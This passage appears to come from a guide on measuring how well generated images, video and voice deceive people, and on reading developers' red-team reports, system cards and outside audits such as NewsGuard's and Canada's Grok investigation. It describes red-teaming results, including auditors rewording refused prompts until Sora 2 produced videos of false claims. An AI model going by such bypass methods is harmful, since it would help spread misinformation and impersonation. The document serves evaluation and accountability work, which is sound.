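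A week later, the effect was 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for audio clips, according to The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses 'medium risk' for political persuasion via text*. These figures seem to be changes in opinion, whereas the 78% and 65% compare AI with humans, so we can't use the two pairs to work out how quickly the effect faded. A campaign that can't afford thousands of human callers may be satisfied with 65% of their effect.

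The test is now mainly of historical interest. By June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had reported that AI beat expert persuaders in writing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour and warns that results for attitudes may not predict behaviour well. A new voice test should therefore measure actions, such as signing a petition, as well as opinions. Heiding and colleagues included OpenAI's voice mode in their scam experiment and expected that using it would lose the scammer money.

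### What incident records can add

Real incidents can be used to check these experiments, because the people in them are not playing a role. According to *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), in March 2026 a former French ambassador to Israel shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, one of hundreds of AI-generated clips on X about the war. Hundreds of accounts shared the video and tens of thousands of people watched it. This case would be a good reason to re-examine any test that concluded that diplomatic experience protects people from such clips.

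The case can't provide a deception rate, because nobody knows how many viewers believed the clip or how many similar clips went unnoticed. Fact-checkers also choose what to investigate. In 2026, for example, they debunked generated group portraits that linked the politician Zohran Mamdani to Jeffrey Epstein.

Fraud statistics have the same missing denominator. The number of reported cases is roughly

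reports = attempts × success rate × share of victims who report AI fraud

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI fraud attempts rise from 10,000 to 40,000 a year, the success rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the share of victims who recognise and report the fraud rises from 5% to 10%. Reports would increase from 5 to 32 even though each attempt had become less likely to succeed. Statistics from identity-checking companies, such as the Entrust figures that Wu and colleagues discuss, can show which kinds of fraud are common among a company's customers, but not how often fraud happens elsewhere or how much fraud the company missed.

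Counts of election advertisements can come closer to measuring exposure if the platform publishes spending and views. But an advertisement "made with AI" may show a generated sunset behind a slogan or a speech that the opponent never gave. A researcher would have to separate these two kinds of advertisement before using the count as evidence of deception, and would still need an experiment to find out whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

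Few of these records name the generator. Most fakes reach investigators as copies, and re-uploading a file or taking a screenshot can remove information about its origin. Someone deceived over the phone may have no recording. An official inquiry sometimes identifies the generator, as when Canada's privacy commissioner found in 2026 that sexualised deepfakes made with Grok had violated people's consent. Developers of hosted services could also compare reported fakes with their own logs, but no such central record exists for downloadable models.

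Incidents are better evidence against a claim of safety than for one. One confirmed case can show that a generator is good enough for a certain kind of fraud, but having no known cases may only mean that the victims haven't noticed.

### Real evidence that people dismiss

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real events. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found across several studies that politicians could gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend. The lie was less believable when the evidence was a video than when it was text, but more realistic generators could make people more willing to believe that a real video is fake.

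People are especially likely to dismiss evidence against their own side. In a second experiment reported by WashU, 50% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats accepted real footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president. For a real clip of Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% and 58%. Averaging the results across parties would hide much of this difference.

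Clark and Lewandowsky tested the effect of false warnings. Telling people that the real video of Carter was a deepfake cut the share who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. For the influencer's real video, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%. People can also be too suspicious without a warning. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, listeners identified human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time.

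In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), 100 participants watched either AI-generated or real videos before a second set that was real for everyone. The study reports that realistic AI videos disrupted confidence in authentic ones. A tester can extend this design by adding a false denial. Half of each group would see a real clip of a politician insulting a voter, and the other half would see the same clip followed by the politician's claim that it is a deepfake. With invented numbers, the share who believe the clip might be:

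| Videos seen first | No denial | False denial |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 80% | 72% |
| Made with the generator | 76% | 60% |

Seeing the generator's output lowers belief by only 4 percentage points when the politician says nothing, but it doubles the effect of the false denial, from 8 points to 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 8-point increase, the tester would need about 960 people in each of the four groups.

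The experiment should also include a fake clip that the politician truthfully denies. If seeing the generator's output makes people more willing to accept this denial but not a false denial of a real clip, they have learned to be careful. If they accept both more often, the generator has made it easier to lie about real clips.

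## Reading developers' red-team reports and outside audits

Most people who have to judge a generator can't run experiments like these and must rely on what the developer publishes, usually a system card or model card. Many describe red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from the system, and give percentages from automatic tests. Nearly all of these percentages measure how well safeguards work. To use one, a reader has to find out what it is a percentage of, which version of the system was tested, and who or what decided whether an output was harmful.

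### Working through the ChatGPT Images 2.5 card

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. A language model first checks each request and refuses those that break OpenAI's policies. A second model then checks the text and images sent to the generator, and the finished image before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested this whole system with prompts written to produce images that break its policies, and software sorted the outcomes. The last column below, which is not in the card, is the number of blocked outcomes divided by the number of blocked outcomes plus unsafe images shown.

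| System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Would-be unsafe outcomes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93% |

For Sunburst, the calculation is

21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09) ≈ 95%

The 1.09% failure rate, about one in 92 prompts, includes the 77% of cases in which the image was safe and the safeguards had nothing to stop. In the remaining cases, they failed about once in 21. This assumes that every blocked request would have produced an unsafe image, which nobody can know for requests refused before the generator started. If only half of the blocked requests would have done so, the safeguards stopped 91% of unsafe images.

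Splitting the figure in two also shows where an improvement came from:

P(unsafe image shown) = P(unsafe without safeguards) × P(safeguards miss it)

Flare showed fewer unsafe images than ChatGPT Images 2.0 because it returned a safe image more often. Its safeguards stopped about the same share of would-be unsafe outcomes. The generator may have left out the harmful part by design, or it may have misinterpreted the request. Misinterpretation offers little protection, because the next model may interpret the request correctly.

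OpenAI ran the same prompts through the old and new systems and compared the results with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the two outcomes differ. The rise in safe images and the fall in blocked requests were statistically significant, but the drop in unsafe images from 1.64% to 1.09% was not.

Errors in the automatic labels could matter more than these differences. If one in 100 of the images the software called safe were unsafe, the true share of unsafe images shown would be about 1.9%.

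OpenAI warns that the test prompts are much more adversarial than ordinary traffic, so multiplying 1.09% by the 3 billion images made with its models each week would overstate the number of unsafe images. If one request in 10,000 were as adversarial as the test prompts, there would be 300,000 such requests a week and about 3,300 unsafe images. The real share is unknown outside the company.

A clumsy fake and a perfect one each count as one unsafe image in this test. OpenAI acknowledges that the new model's realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events, but it reports no experiment on whether people believe the images.

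### Where the card puts deepfakes of real people

OpenAI also breaks the results down by policy. The table gives five of the nine categories for Sunburst, with the same added column.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Would-be unsafe outcomes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
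| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

None of the nine categories is called impersonation. A footnote lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and requests based on images.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but readers can often work it out by finding whole numbers that give the published percentages. The figures for "Other" suggest about 900 prompts, of which about 15 led Sunburst to show an unsafe image, a published failure rate of 1.64%. If 100 of those prompts asked for a real person, the failure rate for real people could be anywhere from zero to 15%, depending on how many of the 15 failures came from those prompts.

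The wrongdoing figures are consistent with 245 prompts, with 25 blocked and seven unsafe images shown. The safeguards therefore stopped 78% of the 32 would-be unsafe outcomes, the lowest share of any category, but with so few outcomes the true share could be from about 61% to 89%. Fraud might fall under wrongdoing, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a forged receipt would count as wrongdoing, or as a violation at all.

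The zero failure rate for extremism may come from as few as 39 prompts, and no failures in 39 prompts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 7%. All the prompt counts given here are the smallest that fit the reported percentages, so the real sets could be two or three times as large.

Blocking rates also depend heavily on who writes the prompts. In FVH-Bench, OpenAI's previous image model refused about 5% of requests for harmful documents and pictures.

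### A biology exam inside a picture

The card also reports a capability test for a different danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for risks of severe harm, tracks three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI ruled out self-improvement because image models can't write and run code in a way that would let them improve AI systems.

For the first two, OpenAI adapted tests designed for language models. The generator had to draw an image containing its visible reasoning and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. For a multiple-choice question, the image might show a page of notes with the letter C at the bottom. If C is correct, the generator gets the mark regardless of the notes.

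This is a reasonable way to test an image model for dangerous knowledge, since instructions for making a pathogen are no safer in a picture than in text. Its obvious weakness is that a model would fail if it knew the answer but drew it illegibly. OpenAI concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biology or cybersecurity, but it did not give the scores. It still applied the biological safeguards it would use for a model that reached the threshold.

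The test grades only the answer letter shown in the image, so a photorealistic page scores the same as a rough sketch with the same letter. A generator could therefore fail every question and still produce a fake receipt that an insurer would pay.

### When persuasion left the framework

OpenAI used to track persuasion, a category closer to deception. The *Sora System Card* (2024), which accompanied its first public video generator, lists persuasion as one of four tracked risks and says that generated video could contribute to it through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering. OpenAI responded with filters, watermarks and limits on depicting public figures. Earlier that year it had reported testing how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, but it did not report such a test for Sora's videos.

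The company removed persuasion from the tracked categories when it revised the framework in April 2025. Its usage policies still restrict deceptive uses, but such restrictions don't require anyone to measure how well a model could mislead people.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions. This suits chatbots and live voice models better than image generators. A claims handler who receives a forged receipt doesn't interact with the model that made it, so a model that is very good at forgery might never come near the threshold.

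The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should assess. Signing it is voluntary, and a specialised image or voice generator may not be powerful or general enough for those provisions to apply.

The European Commission published the final version of a separate code, on marking and labelling generated content, on 10 June 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. That code is voluntary too, but the transparency duties behind it, in Article 50 of the AI Act, have been binding since 2 August. Labelling a file shows viewers where it came from but doesn't test what it could make them do. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that carried an AI label. The Chinese authorities still detained the person who posted it, because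 the claim was false.

### What changed between the Sora cards

Developers don't report the same things from one release to the next, even within a single company.

| | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 | ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | In nine countries; 20 people and the firm Scale AI named | Members of OpenAI's Red Team Network; number not given | None described |
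| Amount of testing | More than 15,000 generations by red teamers | "Thousands" of prompts | Not given |
| Main measure | Share of violating samples stopped | Share of unsafe videos stopped, and of harmless ones let through | Share of all adversarial prompts with each outcome |
| Sexual content stopped | 97.6% | 96.0%, or 98.4% with a real person's likeness | 99% (calculated above) |
| Other misuse of a real person's likeness | No figure | No figure | Inside "Other" |

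The figures in the sexual-content row are roughly comparable, but they are not a ranking, because the test sets, media and definitions of a violation all differ.

The 15,000 generations in the first column show how much testing was done. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the testers were hunting for weaknesses and OpenAI kept changing the system between September and December 2024 as they found them. For example, the testers found gaps in the filters for uploaded pictures and video, and OpenAI then strengthened those filters. Red teaming like this is good at finding failures that nobody had thought of, but a fixed set of prompts is better for estimating how often a known kind of failure happens and for comparing versions.

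The 2024 card uses small samples, but it often states their size. On about 200 samples of nudity and suggestive content, the checks on requests stopped 97.25%, and adding the checks on finished videos raised this to 97.59%, a difference of about one sample. Publishing counts also lets readers catch mistakes. For a filter meant to recognise children, the card gives 99.28% accuracy on pictures of real-looking adults, but its count of 1,334 correct out of 1,370 works out to 97.37%. OpenAI seems to have swapped that figure with the one for fictional adults. The mistake is harmless, but readers couldn't find a similar one in the two later cards, which give no counts.

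OpenAI also tested a filter for deceptive election content on about 500 synthetic prompts. Its recall, the share of prohibited items it caught, was 98.23%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that were prohibited, was 88.80%, so about one flag in nine was a false alarm. Someone who reworded a request after each refusal would test the filter harder than a fixed list of synthetic prompts does.

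OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a better way to isolate the effect of the safeguards. OpenAI ran adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model to see what the generator produces when it tries to comply. It graded the resulting videos and checked how many of the unsafe ones the safeguards would block. Because the videos already exist, OpenAI doesn't have to guess what a blocked request would have produced.

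OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95.1% of videos that broke the rules on violence and 95.5% of those that broke the rules on political persuasion. Out of 1,000 videos that broke the violence rules, 49 would have reached the user. OpenAI also reported the share of harmless videos that got through, which ranged from 94.6% in the self-harm category to 99.1% in extremism and hate. Readers need this second figure because a filter that blocked everything would score 100% on the first. The ChatGPT Images 2.5 card has no equivalent of the second figure.

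A dangerous-capability evaluation needs a helpful-only model too. Evaluators could show viewers the same unfiltered videos, mixed with matched real footage, to test how well someone who gets past the safeguards could use the generator to deceive people. OpenAI published no such result for Sora 2 and gave no separate figure for fraud or impersonation.

Figures like these also go out of date when the product changes. In September 2025, OpenAI restricted uploads of photos of realistic people. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could make videos from photos of family and friends after stating that those people had consented. The September percentages therefore described a system with tighter upload rules. Since OpenAI has discontinued Sora, both cards are now useful mainly as examples of how to report a test.

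### Google's model cards

The safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), released with the video model in May, lists kinds of testing but not results. Specialist teams from outside the development group looked for weaknesses by hand, other tests ran automatically, and reviewers considered ethics and safety before release. Google doesn't report the number of prompts or the failure rate, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards miss one unsafe video in 20 or one in 2,000.

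The section's most informative sentence about impersonation is Google's statement that the model can change what people say in an existing video, and that Google was restricting this feature while working out how to offer it safely. This doesn't tell the reader how convincing the altered speech would be.

Google has since updated its documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (5 November 2026), the image model Nano Banana 2.1 (6 October 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Audio (24 September 2026). The audio card covers the voice-cloning model Flash TTS. An evaluator should start from the card for the exact version under test, because a restriction in place in May could have been lifted by November.

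Capability scores in these cards don't necessarily measure danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* gives Nano Banana 2, as the model is also known, 1,079 points for overall preference when it can reason and search the web, against 1,021 for Nano Banana Pro. If these are ordinary Elo scores, people should prefer the newer model's pictures 58% of the time. The scores don't show whether either model's pictures pass as real.

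Some safety documents rely on results from a different model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* page refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for acceptable uses. The frontier safety section of that card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, relies on tests of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a voice model released in March, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations. Tests of a related model can be good evidence about knowledge of biology that the models share, but they are poor evidence about whether an image model can copy a face or a voice model can imitate someone's daughter.

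Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Tech Report* lists disinformation and fraud among the possible misuses of video generation. But the *Veo 2 Model Card*, which covers an earlier version, reports only "low violation rates" with the filters switched on. Without a number, nobody can compare that result with OpenAI's 1.09% or with the next version of Veo.

### NewsGuard's audits

Outside auditors usually have no access to a helpful-only model or a developer's logs, so they test the public product, which at least shows what an ordinary user would get. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, has done this by asking AI products to illustrate or repeat claims that were already circulating.

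| Product | Published | Prompts | False claim produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (video) | 17 October 2025 | 20 claims, up to three wordings each | 16 of 20 |
| Nano Banana Pro (images) | 3 December 2025 | 30 claims, one wording each | 30 of 30 |
| ChatGPT Voice | 19 February 2026 | 20 claims, three kinds of prompt | 13 of 60 |
| Gemini Live (voice) | 19 February 2026 | The same 60 prompts | 14 of 60 |
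| Alexa+ (voice) | 19 February 2026 | The same 60 prompts | 0 of 60 |

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, report that Sora 2 made videos for 11 of 20 claims on the first attempt. They reworded the nine refused prompts up to twice, and five more succeeded. This raised the share of claims for which Sora 2 made a video from 55% to 80%. With only 20 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

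Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that the safeguards stopped over 95% of violating videos on political persuasion. The two results seem to clash because the tests count different things. OpenAI started from videos that its graders had judged to break a policy, while NewsGuard started from false claims, such as that Coca-Cola would drop its sponsorship of the Super Bowl. A video of a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing this might not fall under any category in OpenAI's table, so the safeguards could let it through without lowering the score.

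OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that the company's policies prohibit misleading others through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acts when it detects misuse. Felix also pointed to visible watermarks, origin data in the files and internal tools for tracing videos, but did not answer a question about how easy the watermark is to remove.

In the 2024 Sora card, OpenAI argued that a protest scene can be legitimate creative work and becomes disinformation only when someone presents it as a current event. This is a reasonable argument for its approach, because a filter that inspects the video can't see the caption someone will add later. The argument is weaker for a fake news broadcast that states the false claim aloud, and most of NewsGuard's videos took that form.

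The image audit, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025), tested Nano Banana Pro on 30 claims, five from each of six subjects, including health, European politics and major brands. The model illustrated all 30 on the first attempt. Google asked to see the images, then did not comment.

Nano Banana Pro's 100% doesn't show that it is more dangerous than Sora 2, because the two tests differed. The researchers left claims about named public officials out of the Sora test because OpenAI designed Sora to refuse them, whereas nine of the Nano Banana Pro prompts involved public figures. The claims also came from different weeks, and one test used still images while the other used video.

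In three cases Nano Banana Pro added believable details that were not in the prompt. For example, it included a real anchor from the channel when asked for a news broadcast, and supplied the executive's name when asked for a post by a restaurant chain's chief executive. Refusal rates don't measure this kind of help, which could matter to a forger who doesn't know what a genuine broadcast or post should contain.

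Neither audit showed the results to viewers. NewsGuard's own analysts judged the output convincing, and they had no comparison group using an older tool. The closest thing to a baseline is Rubinson and Chomnalez's observation that Sora's video of immigration officers detaining a toddler looked more realistic than the blurry picture that had accompanied the original false claim. But that claim had spread with the blurry picture, so better footage may not have been necessary.

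They also found three Sora videos circulating that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying protesters. The videos drew millions of views in total, and many people seemed to believe them despite the visible Sora watermark. This is stronger evidence of deception than the 16 test videos, though it can't show what share of viewers believed them.

In the voice audit, *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested whether voice assistants would repeat false claims in their own voices. The audit involved no voice cloning, so its results need a different reading. For each claim, they used three prompts, which were an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious request for a script presenting it as fact. The overall rates of 22% and 23% are averages across all three. For the malicious requests alone, ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live repeated 45% and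 50% of the claims. NewsGuard's article is inconsistent about which assistant had which rate, but the difference is only one claim out of 20.

An evaluator interested in deliberate misuse should therefore use the figures of about half, and one interested in accidental misinformation should use the results for the innocent questions. Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims in any condition. Amazon attributed this to its guardrails and its partnerships with news organisations, including Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. OpenAI declined to comment and Google did not reply. Better news sources can help an assistant recognise a false story about an election, but they would not stop a speech generator from reading out a plea for money in a daughter's voice.

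### What Canada's privacy commissioner found about Grok

The most detailed outside account of safeguards failing in a released product is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (11 June 2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for companies. X Corp. runs the social network X, and xAI develops the chatbot Grok.

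In July 2025 xAI gave Grok a new image model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable during editing. On 23 and 24 December, X added a button that let users edit images on the platform, including other people's. Within days, users were making large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of real women and children, mostly through Grok's public account on X. The surge came when editing became easier to access, five months after the model improved. An accurate evaluation of the July model could have missed it, so a change to the interface can call for a new risk assessment even if the model stays the same.

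The companies had assessed the risks beforehand, but poorly. xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes a low risk, given its safeguards, and had not considered what would happen if many users tried to make them at once. It made no separate assessment of the public Grok account, arguing that the account only gave access to existing features. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because images from the account appear in public threads by default.

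Counts of the harm vary widely:

| Source | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised deepfakes, 29 December to 8 January (estimate) | About 3 million, including more than 23,000 images of children |
| News reports | Sexualised images over about the same period (estimate) | 1.8 million |
| X Corp. | Posts removed by 6 March after reports from users in Canada | 126 |
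| xAI | Deepfakes made in the standalone Grok app | No reliable method of counting |

X's count of 126 removals is compatible with the millions of images because it covers only posts that someone in Canada reported and X then identified as abusive. It therefore mainly measures the complaints process. The commissioner took no position on the total.

The effect of the fixes was just as hard to measure. The companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December, and xAI introduced its main technical restrictions on 8 and 14 January. X later reported that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but the commissioner objected that X had not given the starting figure. For example, if Grok had been making 2 million such images a month, it would still be making 1 million.

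A separate analysis by the non-profit AI Forensics seems to show a larger drop. People in minimal clothing appeared in over half of the Grok images it examined from late December, and in close to 10% of a sample from mid-January. But this share would also fall if users made more pictures of landscapes, and an image of someone in minimal clothing isn't necessarily a deepfake or one its subject objected to.

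The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports the commissioner's finding that both companies broke the law by using people's personal information without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The companies had argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. They rejected the findings, said they were taking all reasonable steps, and refused a recommendation to suspend the image generator until they could show that its safeguards worked. The report notes that the commissioner can't order a suspension under current law.

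The companies agreed to annual audits by an independent third party and to quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards work. In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada still considered the complaint unresolved because the companies had described their new safeguards but had not shown that they worked.

The quarterly reports may not settle the matter if they count only removed posts, because that number could rise with either better detection or more abuse. An authorised auditor could provide more useful evidence by running the same set of adversarial requests each quarter on every version of Grok and publishing how many produced a prohibited image. The auditor would also need to add new requests each time and report those results separately, because xAI could train its filters to recognise the old ones.
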